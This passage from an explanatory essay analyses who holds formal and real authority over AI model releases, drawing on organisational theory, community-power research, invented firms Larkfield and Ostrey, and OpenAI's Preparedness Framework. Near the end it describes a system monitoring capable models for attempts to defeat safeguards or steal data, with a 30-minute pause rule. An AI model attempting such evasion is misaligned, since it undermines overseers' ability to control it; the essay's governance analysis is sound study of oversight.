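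Sequential attention, or dealing with goals one at a time, lets a company pursue incompatible goals for years because nobody has to compare them. Larkfield's managers might spend the spring writing a safety policy and the autumn catching up with a rival. An outsider who took the policy for a settled preference would misjudge what the company did in the autumn, even though nobody had lied. Someone has to choose between the goals when a worrying test result arrives in the week of a planned launch. Such decisions are better evidence of a company's priorities than its statements in quieter periods.

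The research that *Content and process* reviews is mixed on whether financial pressure makes organisations give safety a lower priority. Gaba and Greve studied how airlines changed their fleets in response to safety and profitability. Replacing aircraft models with poor safety records is expensive, yet airlines responded more strongly to safety problems when profits were low. Their explanation is that managers who are failing on several goals prioritise the one they think survival depends on, and a crash can destroy an airline. Rowley and colleagues studied firms that did badly on an external rating of their governance, and found that the unprofitable ones were the least likely to adopt the practices the rating rewarded.

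An AI developer that is short of money might therefore keep the safety measures its leaders think prevent a ruinous accident and drop those they regard as good for its reputation. This inference is tentative because investigators can usually trace a plane crash to an airline within days, while harm from an AI model may be spread out and hard to attribute.

A company may maintain disagreement on purpose. Brunsson (1986) describes organisations that respond to inconsistent demands by recruiting people who openly reject their colleagues' norms or perceptions. A developer that hires its critics to run a safety team could be doing this. Hiring them shows that the company wants to include their point of view, but it is poor evidence that anyone will follow their advice.

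Members of a coalition also use information as a bargaining tool. Cyert and March expected departments to slant what they pass on, and recipients to correct for the slant. Giving one person more control increases everyone else's incentive to lobby her. Gibbons describes a 2015 model by the economist Michael Powell in which firms limit this lobbying by restricting the flow of information or a decision-maker's freedom to respond to it. A rule that keeps product managers out of safety committee meetings could therefore be there to protect the committee from their lobbying, even though it may look like needless bureaucracy.

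Michael Jensen and William Meckling went further in an influential 1976 paper, describing the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals, including its managers, workers, lenders and suppliers. They argued that asking what a firm wants makes no more sense than asking what the wheat market wants, because the behaviour of both results from many people pursuing their own ends. They were especially interested in the costs of having one person act for another. These include what owners spend on monitoring managers, what managers spend on reassuring owners, and the loss that remains because managers still don't do exactly what the owners would like.

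This view is a useful reminder to read the contracts, because a delivery date that Larkfield has agreed with a large customer may constrain a release more than the safety committee's charter does. But hardly anyone could specify in a contract what will count as an adequate safeguard for a model that doesn't exist yet. Gibbons notes that people inside organisations often can't put decisions into contracts, which is why they bargain with promises about policy. Cyert and March's account is therefore probably the better guide to safety decisions.

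### Rules that staff do not follow

Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's official rules and what its members do, as when a company has a clear policy that its staff don't follow. Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* why such a gap can last and even help the organisation survive.

Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many policies, offices and procedures because the public, the professions and the courts regard them as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not it improves the work. They mention safety as one of the issues that lead organisations to add new programmes and new kinds of professional. But general rules often fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources can conflict. Enforcing them all would disrupt the work, and careful inspection would reveal how much people ignore them in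 practice. Managers can keep the rules and still get the work done by connecting the two only loosely. They delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and collect little data on results. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders find it hard to judge an organisation's output, and they listed research and development units alongside schools and government agencies. AI developers fit this description only in part, because customers can tell fairly quickly whether a model writes good code but can't easily tell whether the developer has tested it properly for catastrophic risks. A developer may therefore track its models' commercial performance closely while its safety policy has little effect on its daily work.

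The theory predicts that developers' published safety policies will resemble each other more than their practices do, and that the wording will be vague where a precise rule would force a developer to give something up. It also predicts that developers will display confidence in their own procedures and avoid inspections that could show this confidence to be misplaced. Outsiders may cooperate in this, because boards and accrediting bodies often accept credentials at face value.

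Vague wording alone is weak evidence of decoupling. The unmeasurable thresholds that Stelling and colleagues found fit the theory, but an honest developer could write the same ones because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk. Similar policies are weak evidence too, because developers may have copied a good template from one another. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, notes that many researchers treated similarity among organisations as the cause of an idea's spread, when it is better understood as a possible result. An investigator has to compare a policy with what staff did when it applied to establish decoupling.

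A gap between rules and practice need not involve bad faith. Meyer and Rowan stress that staff often work hard informally to make things turn out well. Larkfield's engineers might be more cautious than the policy, for example by delaying a release because of a danger that no written threshold covers. Legal enforcement, such as California's, could also change the pattern by making it riskier for developers to ignore their own frameworks. They can respond by following their frameworks more closely or by weakening them.

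### Formal and real authority

Formal and real authority can diverge even if everyone follows the rules. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of how this happens. In it, a superior, such as a chief executive, and a subordinate, such as her head of testing, have to choose one of several projects, or none. At Larkfield, the projects could be plans for releasing an AI model, each with its own date and safeguards. The two may prefer different plans.

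1. The company gives one of them formal authority. Suppose that the superior has it.
2. Both of them investigate. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and some projects are bad enough that picking one at random would be worse than doing nothing. The superior learns everything about the projects with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Each can raise this probability by working harder, but each further increase costs more effort than the last.
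3. If the subordinate is informed, he recommends the project that he likes best.
4. If the superior is informed, she picks the project that she likes best, whatever he has recommended. If she is not, she approves his recommendation. If neither of them knows anything, the company does nothing.

The subordinate has real authority when he is informed and the superior is not. If the superior is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, this happens with probability (1−E)e. The table compares a busy superior with an attentive one who has the same formal right to decide.

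| Outcome | Probability | Busy superior (E = 0.3, e = 0.8) | Attentive superior (E = 0.8, e = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superior chooses | E | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| The subordinate has real authority | (1−E)e | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| The company does nothing | (1−E)(1−e) | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Because the superior and the subordinate share some interests, she approves recommendations that she can't evaluate. Let B be the value to her of the project she likes best. If the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead, she gets αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely his choice suits her. As long as α is above zero, she does better by approving than by doing nothing. Her expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of her effort, is EB + (1−E)eαB. If B is 100, α is 0.6 and she is busy, this comes to 30 + 33.6, or 63.6, and more than half of it comes from the subordinate's decisions.

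She also has less reason to investigate when her subordinate shares her interests. The benefit of raising E by a small amount is proportional to (1−αe)B. With B at 100 and e at 0.8, this is 28 if α is 0.9, and 84 if α is 0.2. She therefore gains three times as much from extra checking when the subordinate's aims are far from hers. So a chief executive who never questions her safety team may trust it, be too busy to check, or both.

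An uninformed superior has less reason to approve recommendations automatically if one of the recommended projects could do her real harm. Aghion and Tirole show that her formal authority is still useful in that case, provided that she can verify the subordinate's evidence. She can refuse to approve any project until he proves that it is not the harmful one.

### The cost of intervening

The table kept e at 0.8 in both cases, but a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to investigate. In the model, he increases his effort until the burden of a little more equals its benefit to him, (1−E)b, where b is what he gains from his favourite project. When E rises from 0.3 to 0.8, this benefit falls by more than two-thirds.

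Suppose that the burden of each further increase in e is proportional to e itself. The subordinate's probability of being informed then falls from 0.8 to about 0.23, and his real authority falls to about 0.05 instead of 0.16. The probability that at least one of them understands the projects barely changes, from 0.86 to 0.85. The superior makes many more of the choices, but her extra work has only replaced his. At Larkfield, the chief executive might start reading test reports just as the testing team stops looking for unexpected problems.

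The subordinate may also withhold early information that would make the superior's investigation easier. Sharing it helps her find a good project, but it also makes her more likely to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole find that he gains from sharing only if β, the fraction of b he can expect when she gets her way, is greater than e. If e is 0.8, he shares the information when β is 0.9 and withholds it when β is 0.5. A chief executive may therefore hear least from a safety team that is well informed and disagrees with her.

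A superior could get a subordinate to investigate more by giving him formal authority, because nobody could then overrule him, but she would lose control over the choice. The model predicts that superiors delegate decisions that matter little to them, or that they trust the subordinate to make, and keep the rest. The release of a frontier AI model matters a great deal to a chief executive, so she will probably keep the formal right to decide it.

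A superior can still lose real authority over a decision in several ways. One is overload, since a superior with many subordinates can't investigate each one's work thoroughly. Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is good for a company, because subordinates work harder if they know their superior is too busy to interfere. Urgency has a similar effect, because a superior with little time makes only a brief check. A product manager whose plan would not survive close study may therefore present it late, although a late proposal can itself look suspicious. If several superiors have different aims, the subordinate may be able to play them off against each other, but a veto by one of them can also become more likely.

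Whether a superior overrules a decision also depends on how hard it is to reverse. If a subordinate can start a project without approval and the superior can only stop it afterwards, she will stop it only when continuing would do more damage than stopping. A board that reviews releases after launch will therefore overrule fewer of them than a board that reviews them beforehand, even if its directors are just as well informed.

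The model omits much that matters in AI companies. It assumes that people know either everything or nothing about a project, whereas safety tests usually produce partial evidence that experts interpret differently. It sets the value of doing nothing at a known zero, but delaying a release while a rival advances can leave a company worse off, and an executive may choose to go ahead without understanding the risk. An uninformed superior in the model never overrules an informed subordinate, though real executives sometimes do, out of conviction or because a launch date is close. The payoffs go only to the superior and the subordinate, so harm to the public counts only if one of them cares about it or has to pay for it.

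The model also assumes that staff carry out whatever the superior chooses. Gibbons observes that most economic models of authority don't include orders, because whatever the boss chooses simply happens. He contrasts this with Chester Barnard's 1938 advice that executives should not issue orders that people cannot or will not obey. Researchers who could resign together have influence that the formula (1−E)e does not capture.

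### What to look for

An investigator would look for different records under each theory. Suppose that Larkfield has released a model that critics say its policy required it to withhold. For each theory, the table lists what the investigator could look for and a finding that would count against the theory as an explanation of this release.

| Theory | What to look for | Evidence against it in this case |
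|---|---|---|
| Decision structure | The rule that makes a release the company's own act, and whether staff followed it | Staff settled the release elsewhere and held the formal vote later |
| Group agency | Separate findings on the threshold, the safeguards and the release, and who chose the voting rule | The members agreed on every question, so any rule would have given the same result |
| Coalition | Promises that departments exchanged beforehand, and whether anyone compared safety with the launch date directly | One person imposed her own priorities and offered the others nothing |
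| Nexus of contracts | Deadlines and penalties in agreements with customers, investors and suppliers | Nobody involved stood to gain or lose under a contract because of the date |
| Decoupling | What staff did on earlier occasions when the policy required a delay | The policy had repeatedly stopped releases that managers wanted |
| Formal and real authority | How long the decision-maker had the evidence, and how many other decisions she faced that week | She had not studied the evidence but overruled those who had |

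Several of these explanations can be true at once. A committee may have voted directly on whether to release a model, rather than on each premise, because a coalition of managers preferred that rule, and the chief executive may have approved the result because she had no time to read the report. The investigator can separate these explanations by asking what would have changed the outcome. If the same committee would have withheld the model by voting on each premise, the voting rule mattered. If the chief executive would have stopped the release after reading the report, her workload mattered as well.

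An investigator looking at Larkfield's twenty accepted recommendations would also want the drafts, to see whether the committee had removed anything before sending them. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at who benefits from the decisions and who "gets courted in the organization". If product managers spend the week before a release lobbying the head of testing instead of the chief executive, they probably believe the head of testing decides.

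## Methods for finding out who decides

Product managers who lobby the head of testing show that they believe that person has power. Sociologists and political scientists used such beliefs more systematically in the 1950s and 1960s, when they were arguing about who governed American cities. They developed four methods, based on who holds office, who has a reputation for influence, who prevails in particular decisions, and who keeps matters from coming up for decision. All four can help in studying companies, though each can lead an investigator to the wrong person.

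### Offices and reputations

The positional method assumes that the people in the top posts make the decisions. C. Wright Mills relied on it heavily in *The Power Elite* (1956), his book about the leaders of American business, government and the armed forces. Anyone can repeat it using public records, but it identifies only formal authority. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl imagined an "XYZ Corporation" whose president gets immediate compliance with every new policy he announces. An investigation then shows that the head of the sales department proposed each policy to him beforehand. Someone working from the organisation chart would name the president and might never interview the head of sales.

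The reputational method is to ask well-informed people who has power. The sociologist Floyd Hunter used it in Atlanta for his book *Community Power Structure* (1953). Domhoff's *Atlanta*, a sympathetic account, describes how Hunter did it. He collected 175 names from lists of leaders in business, government, civic organisations and local society. Fourteen professionals who knew the city well picked out the most important people on the lists, and Hunter kept the 40 names with the most votes. He interviewed 27 of the 40, asking them who the city's most important leaders were and what issues it faced. Only five people outside the 40 received four or more nominations, and he added them to the list.

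Most of the people he interviewed believed that a small number of men ran the city, mainly the owners, executives and lawyers of its largest businesses. New policies usually began in conversation over lunch or at a social club. If an idea seemed promising, its supporters tested it on other business circles and then in private discussion groups. The Chamber of Commerce or a civic organisation proposed it in public only after its supporters had broad agreement. An investigator who started from the public proposal would have missed most of the process.

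The answers also depended on the question. A majority named the chairman of Coca-Cola as the most important leader in Atlanta, but 21 of the 27 thought the chairman of Georgia Power & Light would be the best man to head a new policy committee. Coca-Cola's chairman was busy with state and national affairs and left most local matters to his vice-presidents and lawyers.

Critics said that Hunter's results depended on his choice of judges and the wording of his questions, and that a reputation might reflect newspaper publicity or a single success. Dahl objected that Hunter had asked who should lead an unspecified "project". If Hunter had asked separately about taxes, schools and new industry, he might have got three different rankings. Domhoff replies that Hunter did find different people leading on different issues.

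In 1964 the political scientist M. Kent Jennings published a second study of Atlanta, which again identified 23 of Hunter's top 27 leaders. That result alone shows only that reputations are stable. But Jennings also found that most of the people with a reputation for influence had influenced at least one of the issues he examined. Since he doubted much of what Hunter had concluded, this is fairly good evidence that reputations contain some information about power.

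At an AI developer, the reputational method would probably overrate executives who give interviews and underrate a security chief little known outside the company. Asking staff narrow questions, such as "Whom would you have to persuade to postpone this release?", reduces the problem because they can answer from experience. If asked "Who has power here?", they may just repeat the organisation chart.

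### Decisions, and matters that never reach one

In 1958 Dahl complained that Hunter had not tested his hypothesis on "an array of specific cases", according to Who Rules America?'s *Power Structure Research*. Dahl had begun studying such cases in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1957, and he published the results in *Who Governs?* (1961). His approach, the decisional method, was to reconstruct decisions about party nominations, public education and urban redevelopment. Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* says that Dahl judged the most influential people to be those who successfully initiated proposals, and found that they differed from one issue area to the next.

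Dahl looked at eight education decisions from 1953 to 1959, on matters such as eye tests, teachers' promotions and money for school libraries. Nearly all the successful participants held official positions in the school system, and the most important were Mayor Richard Lee and his appointees to the Board of Education. Business leaders took a much larger part in redevelopment, particularly as members of an official advisory committee, but Dahl concluded that this committee simply approved what the mayor wanted.

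Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, disputes most of these findings. He says Dahl had no access to written records, interviewed too few people, and believed what Lee and his aides told him about their own importance. Domhoff later used archives and further interviews, and concluded that downtown businesses and Yale University had backed redevelopment earlier and more strongly than anyone else. He argues that the programme took off in 1954 and 1955 because of changes in federal law and decisions by state authorities rather than the mayor's skill.

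Domhoff also objects to Dahl's choice of school decisions. The city's Board of Finance, whose members came overwhelmingly from business, prepared spending estimates that the elected aldermen could cut but not increase. The eight decisions Dahl studied therefore fell within limits that other people had set. Domhoff concludes that business had a "hammerlock" on the schools. This goes too far, because the mayor appointed the Board. Its members may have restrained the mayor, or he may have picked people who already agreed with him. An investigator could tell which was true only from a case in which the mayor and the Board disagreed.

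Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised a more general problem in their 1962 article "Two Faces of Power", arguing that Dahl had looked at who could initiate or veto proposals and had ignored people who could prevent a proposal from being considered. In "Decisions and Nondecisions" (1963), they defined "nondecision-making" as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. An AI developer's safety committee could win every argument about releases and still have little power if the chief executive never let it discuss training runs.

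The agenda-based method is hard to apply, because nobody can observe a decision that didn't happen. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticised Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate issues that someone covertly suppressed from issues that never arose because of a general bias in the community. In a company, only covert suppression points to a particular person. The method is therefore most useful when suppression has left evidence, such as a withdrawn draft or a refused request for a test. The method also departs less from Dahl's work than it may seem. Baldwin notes that Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of the six measures of influence Dahl used in New Haven, and that Dahl's general concept of power was broad enough to include control of the agenda.

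### Dahl's measure and its traps

That concept comes from the 1957 article, where Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B "would not otherwise do". If a man on a street corner commands drivers to keep to the right, and they all do, he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. Dahl's measure of power, M, compares what happens when someone acts with what happens when they don't:

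M = P(outcome if the unit acts) − P(outcome if the unit does not act)

For example, suppose a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a book over the holidays, and that this rises to 99 per cent if his teacher threatens to fail him. The teacher's power over his holiday reading, M, is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If the threat made no difference, M would be zero.

Dahl's measure of power, M, applies to one kind of decision at a time. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their apparent influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. Senator Byrd came near the top on tax and economic policy and near the bottom on foreign policy. Similarly, a safety unit might have great influence over releases and none over training.

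Suppose that the safety unit at Ostrey, the invented rival of Larkfield, has objected to 5 of the company's last 20 proposed launches. Two of those 5 went ahead, a probability of 0.40, compared with 14 of the other 15, a probability of 0.93. M is therefore 0.40 − 0.93, or −0.53. The minus sign means that launches were less likely after an objection, and a difference this large makes the unit look powerful.

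But the unit presumably objects to models with bad test results, and the chief executive might have cancelled some of those launches even if it hadn't objected. The next table divides the same 20 launches by test results.

| Test results | Launches that went ahead after an objection | Launches that went ahead without an objection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2 of 5 (0.40) | 1 of 2 (0.50) | 0.10 |
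| Good | No objections | 13 of 13 (1.00) | None to calculate |
| All | 2 of 5 (0.40) | 14 of 15 (0.93) | 0.53 |

Among models with poor results, an objection lowered the probability of launch by only 0.10. Most of the original difference came from the test results. Only two models with poor results drew no objection, so the comparison is fragile, but an investigator who has the test results should always make it.

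The unit could also score well by guessing the chief executive's decisions. Dahl described a "chameleon", a senator who takes no position until he can tell how the majority will vote, then votes the same way. He would appear to have great influence while having none. Similarly, if Ostrey's safety unit objected only to launches that the chief executive had already decided to cancel, its objections would seem to succeed every time. Dahl could not rule this out for his senators because he had no systematic record of their positions before each vote, so he had to use the votes themselves. To rule it out at Ostrey, an investigator would need to know when the unit made each objection and when the chief executive made up her mind.

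People also adjust their behaviour to what they expect others to accept. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills that it is likely to pass. All of them may become law without his having any power over Congress. At Ostrey, this could bias the measure in either direction:

- Product managers may have dropped 4 other launches because they expected the safety unit to object. If these count as launches that the unit stopped, only 2 of 9 went ahead (0.22), and the difference rises from 0.53 to 0.71.
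- The safety unit may have kept quiet about 5 launches that worried it because it expected to lose. If it had objected to them in vain, 7 of 10 launches would have gone ahead after an objection (0.70), compared with 9 of 10 without one (0.90). The difference would fall to 0.20.

Visibility is an even greater problem for an outsider, who may know about the 16 models Ostrey launched but not the 4 launches it cancelled. Every case she can see went ahead, with or without an objection, so she would calculate a difference of zero however powerful the unit was. Even someone with the full record has few cases. If one more of the 5 disputed launches had gone ahead, the difference would have been 0.33 instead of 0.53. The formula is therefore more useful as a reminder to ask what would have happened otherwise than as a score for comparing companies.

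### A procedure for an outsider

The following steps combine the four methods, so that an error in one has a chance of showing up in another.

1. Fix the decision and the date. "Who decided on 3 March to give business customers access to the model?" has an answer that evidence can support or refute. "Who controls safety at Ostrey?" invites the same confusion as Hunter's unspecified project.
2. Read the rules that applied on that date, in an archived copy if the company has changed them since. Note who could propose the decision, who had to agree, who could only advise, and what would have happened if nobody acted. If a body votes, a calculation of voting power can show how often each member could change the result. At this stage the investigator has a hypothesis about formal authority and nothing more.
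3. Trace who appointed whom, and who could remove them. New Haven's Board of Finance looks like an independent check on the mayor until one learns that he appointed it. For an outside supervisor of an AI developer, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension".
4. Reconstruct past cases. For each one, write a timeline of who raised the matter, who prepared the options, who objected and who changed position. Include cancelled launches, delayed launches and plans that someone withdrew before a meeting. If staff will talk, ask people in different units separately, and about particular decisions.
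5. Look for an overruled objection. The investigator can learn more from one disagreement between the safety unit and the chief executive than from twenty unanimous decisions. She should check that the loser really objected, and didn't just register a concern for the record.
6. Test for reversal. Find out who could have undone the decision, whether anyone tried, and what it would have cost them. If another unit regularly reverses a committee's decisions, the committee is not the decision unit, whatever its charter says.
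7. Grade the confidence of the answer. It is high if a record from the time shows a disagreement and its outcome, and an independent source confirms it. It is moderate if the rules agree with at least one well-documented case, and low if the answer depends on rules, titles or reputation alone. The investigator should also state what finding would change her mind.

Many investigations will get no further than the third step. The investigator can then say who had the right to decide, but should leave open who actually did. She should also set a date to recheck the answer.

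### How much to trust the evidence

The ranking below is a judgement about which evidence best shows who actually made a decision. Records written at the time and not intended for the public are generally more trustworthy than later accounts. A statement is also more credible if its author could be punished for lying.

| Rank | Evidence | Reason for its rank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Court records, especially internal emails and minutes that a court has ordered a company to produce | People wrote them while the decision was under way | The parties select what to file, and a legal complaint contains only one side's allegations |
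| 2 | Sworn testimony | Lying is a crime, and opposing lawyers can question the witness | Witnesses forget, and they protect themselves |
| 3 | Leaks | They can include internal documents from the time | The leaker chooses what to reveal, and outsiders may be unable to check an anonymous account |
| 4 | System cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that developers publish with new models | They concern a particular model and release | The company writes them and can leave out disagreements |
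| 5 | Safety policies and charters | They show who is supposed to decide | Staff may not follow them |
| 6 | Job titles | They show who holds a post | They rarely specify what the holder can approve or stop |

The ranking is different for formal authority, because a charter or policy is the best evidence of who has the right to decide. Individual pieces of evidence can also rank higher or lower than is usual for their type. Leaked minutes that several participants confirm may be stronger evidence than the testimony of an executive who is defending his own conduct. Five news articles that repeat one anonymous account count as only one source.

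Investigators can also misjudge good evidence. While Dahl was studying New Haven, an official in the city's redevelopment agency told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing happened in the city without the support of its largest bank. According to Domhoff, the assistant wrote in his report that this "Sounds like a quote from Hunter". Domhoff thinks Dahl's team did not take the claim seriously. The official may have been exaggerating, but his remark deserved a follow-up because it contradicted what the team expected to find.

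### Four things a developer should be able to state

Developers could spare outsiders much of this work by answering the question themselves. In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a test for such answers, which must contain four things:

- A named owner, meaning a person with defined authority whom others can question afterwards. A committee or job title is not enough.
- A date on which the arrangement came into force, or will do so.
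- A number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged, how many changed as a result, or how long the checks took.
- A stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation. If neither has happened, the developer must say so.

They would publicly label any response that lacks one of the four as a non-answer. They also ask each developer for a "governance map" showing who holds each power, who can override them, and which body must be told about an override. A developer could publish all this without revealing anything about its models' capabilities.

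Ostrey would fail the test by saying that "our safety unit oversees every launch". It would do much better by saying that since 1 March its head of safety, Ines Calder, has had the power to stop any launch, and that her unit has objected to 5 of 20 launches and stopped 3. Readers could then ask why the other 2 went ahead if Calder can stop any launch. She may have changed her mind, or someone may have overruled her.

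A complete answer still wouldn't prove that Calder has real authority. The chief executive may no longer have wanted the three launches she stopped. An investigator should also ask whether a stop has ever held when the chief executive wanted the launch to go ahead.

Requiring a single owner is also a problem when a decision needs the agreement of several people. If neither the chief executive nor the board can release a model without the other, naming only the chief executive is misleading. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly allow for this by asking for a record of everyone who supplied evidence, challenged the decision or had responsibility for it. It would be simpler to name everyone whose agreement was necessary.

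The most serious objection is that naming people changes how they behave. A company might choose a fairly junior owner and blame her when something goes wrong. An owner who fears blame might refuse anything she would find hard to defend, even if it was safe and useful. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this danger and compare such an owner to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing to operate on very sick patients. They want reviewers to judge how the owner made the decision rather than how it turned out, by asking whether she disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left her critics alone.

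This reply is sensible but incomplete, as Rosenbacke and colleagues admit, because a complex failure may not trace back to any one decision or person. After a disaster, the public may not care whether the owner followed a good process. An owner may also learn to produce an impressive file instead of making a better decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't claim to have shown that their measures will work, and three of them disclose that they develop tools for reviewing such decisions.

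Even so, defensive caution is probably less of a danger at an AI developer than in surgery. Patients who die in surgery are easier to count than patients a surgeon declines to operate on. At a developer, everyone notices a late launch, while the harm from a premature one may be slow to appear and hard to trace. Some personal accountability for approving a release could correct that imbalance. Scapegoating is the greater worry for an investigator, because a company can name someone to divert attention from the people who decided. The investigator should record what the named owner knew at the time and whether the owner could have stopped the decision. If not, the investigator should keep looking for someone who could.

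## Who decides according to the developers' own documents

OpenAI's written rules about who decides are among the most detailed of any AI developer's. They assign a person or body to nearly every stage of a release, so readers can see who has formal authority.

Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets out who makes decisions under the framework. The framework covers three kinds of AI capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI tracks these because each could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

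### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI describes the following route for any model that the framework covers:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report. It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.
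3. For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works, and how much risk would remain.
4. The SAG judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. "OpenAI Leadership" makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk.
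6. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand information about it. The Board may reverse the decision or order a different course.

Appendix B defines "Leadership" as the chief executive or one person whom the chief executive designates. This person appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and provides the resources for carrying out the framework. Leadership can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI states this explicitly and adds that the SAG cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by refusing to finish its work.

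Power within the SAG is just as concentrated, because its chair makes any final decision the group needs. A recommendation to release a model could go forward over the objections of every other member, so the statement "the SAG recommended release" doesn't show whether many members agreed or only the chair. OpenAI also asks the SAG to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable, but it means the advisers have already taken some account of disruption to the company before the chief executive weighs it.

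One passage seems to give the SAG a decision of its own. The SAG makes "the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and a model outside the framework needs neither report. But Appendix B gives the chief executive "all final decisions". Lawyers usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one, which would leave questions of coverage with the SAG. The chief executive could still act without the SAG, so its authority over coverage depends on his willingness to use the procedure.

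At the last step, Appendix B of the framework lets the SSC review decisions but gives the power to reverse them to the Board. OpenAI went further in its October 2025 undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, which let the SSC itself require safeguards and halt a release. An investigator who read only the framework would miss that power. The SSC gets its reports from the chief executive, and Appendix B gives the SAG no direct way to take a disagreement to the directors.

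### Who can end a halt

The framework's strictest rule applies to models at the Critical level. In all three areas, OpenAI promises to halt further development until "we have specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but it doesn't say who specifies them. Amendments to the framework follow the same process as releases, in which the SAG recommends, the chief executive decides, and the Board can reverse the decision. On paper, the chief executive is therefore bound by the halt and can also approve the standard that ends it. Somebody has to have this power, and a good standard may take months of honest work, but an investigator should compare the date of the standard with the date on which the company wanted to resume.

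The framework also uses "we" where OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The framework does not name a unit to make these judgements. They probably fall to the chief executive, since he makes all final decisions.

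Staff can learn more than the public about a disagreement. OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, the company promises to publish its tests and its reasons for going ahead, but it does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation. An outsider can therefore find out whether the chief executive followed the advice only through an employee, a leak or a court order.

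Version 2 also gave safety drills, which the previous version had included, lower priority than continuously attacking and assessing the company's safeguards. Those attacks can show whether a safeguard works but not whether anyone in the company can stop a launch, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to test their ability to stop one.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework by the start of December 2026, although it promised one that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The company cited the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its coming model Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattack.

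OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating on 1 September and linked to the April 2025 framework (version 2) as its authority. On 18 November OpenAI wrote that staff *may* review a determination from its safety reviews with the SAG, and that the SSC oversees the outcome. Version 2 sends every covered release to the SAG, so the newer wording could mean that the group now has a smaller role, or it could just be imprecise. Until a new framework appears, version 2 remains the best text for judging who has the formal right to decide.

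The August announcement added one stopping rule. OpenAI now runs a system that monitors its most capable models during training and testing for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

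Under this rule, doubt is a reason to stop, whereas Appendix B lets the chief executive release a model without waiting for the SAG to resolve its doubts. The 30-minute rule also gives a decision to people far below the chief executive, because nobody could assemble a committee in time. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if the three teams disagree, whether one of them can pause the work alone, or who can restart it. Who can restart it matters most, because one of the three is a research team with a deadline, and the teams control very little if a senior manager can restart the run five minutes later.

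The rule applies to tests that use software tools and to training with tools by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In both cases it applies only if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On 7 August OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Whoever decides which activities the system must monitor also decides where the 30-minute rule can operate.

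### A second framework and two companies

On 28 May, OpenAI introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* as an explanation of how the company meets new legal requirements. The announcement described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Under the new framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI.

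The Irish company's directors also oversee severe risks "for EU purposes". OpenAI does not say whether they could stop a release in Europe that the chief executive had approved. If they could, European and American releases would have different decision units. If they could only ask questions, their role would be closer to that of Larkfield's board, which let the release stand. The document refers readers back to Appendix B for details of how OpenAI decides on releases.

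That reference leaves some decisions unassigned, because the two frameworks cover different risks. The legal document sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. The Preparedness Framework leaves persuasion to other company policies, and under Appendix B the SAG assesses risks only in the three tracked areas. It is therefore unclear who accepts the residual risk that a model will help someone manipulate an election. The SAG may advise on it, since OpenAI says that the group's recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a risk. The document states that a model "may be approved" but does not name who approves it.

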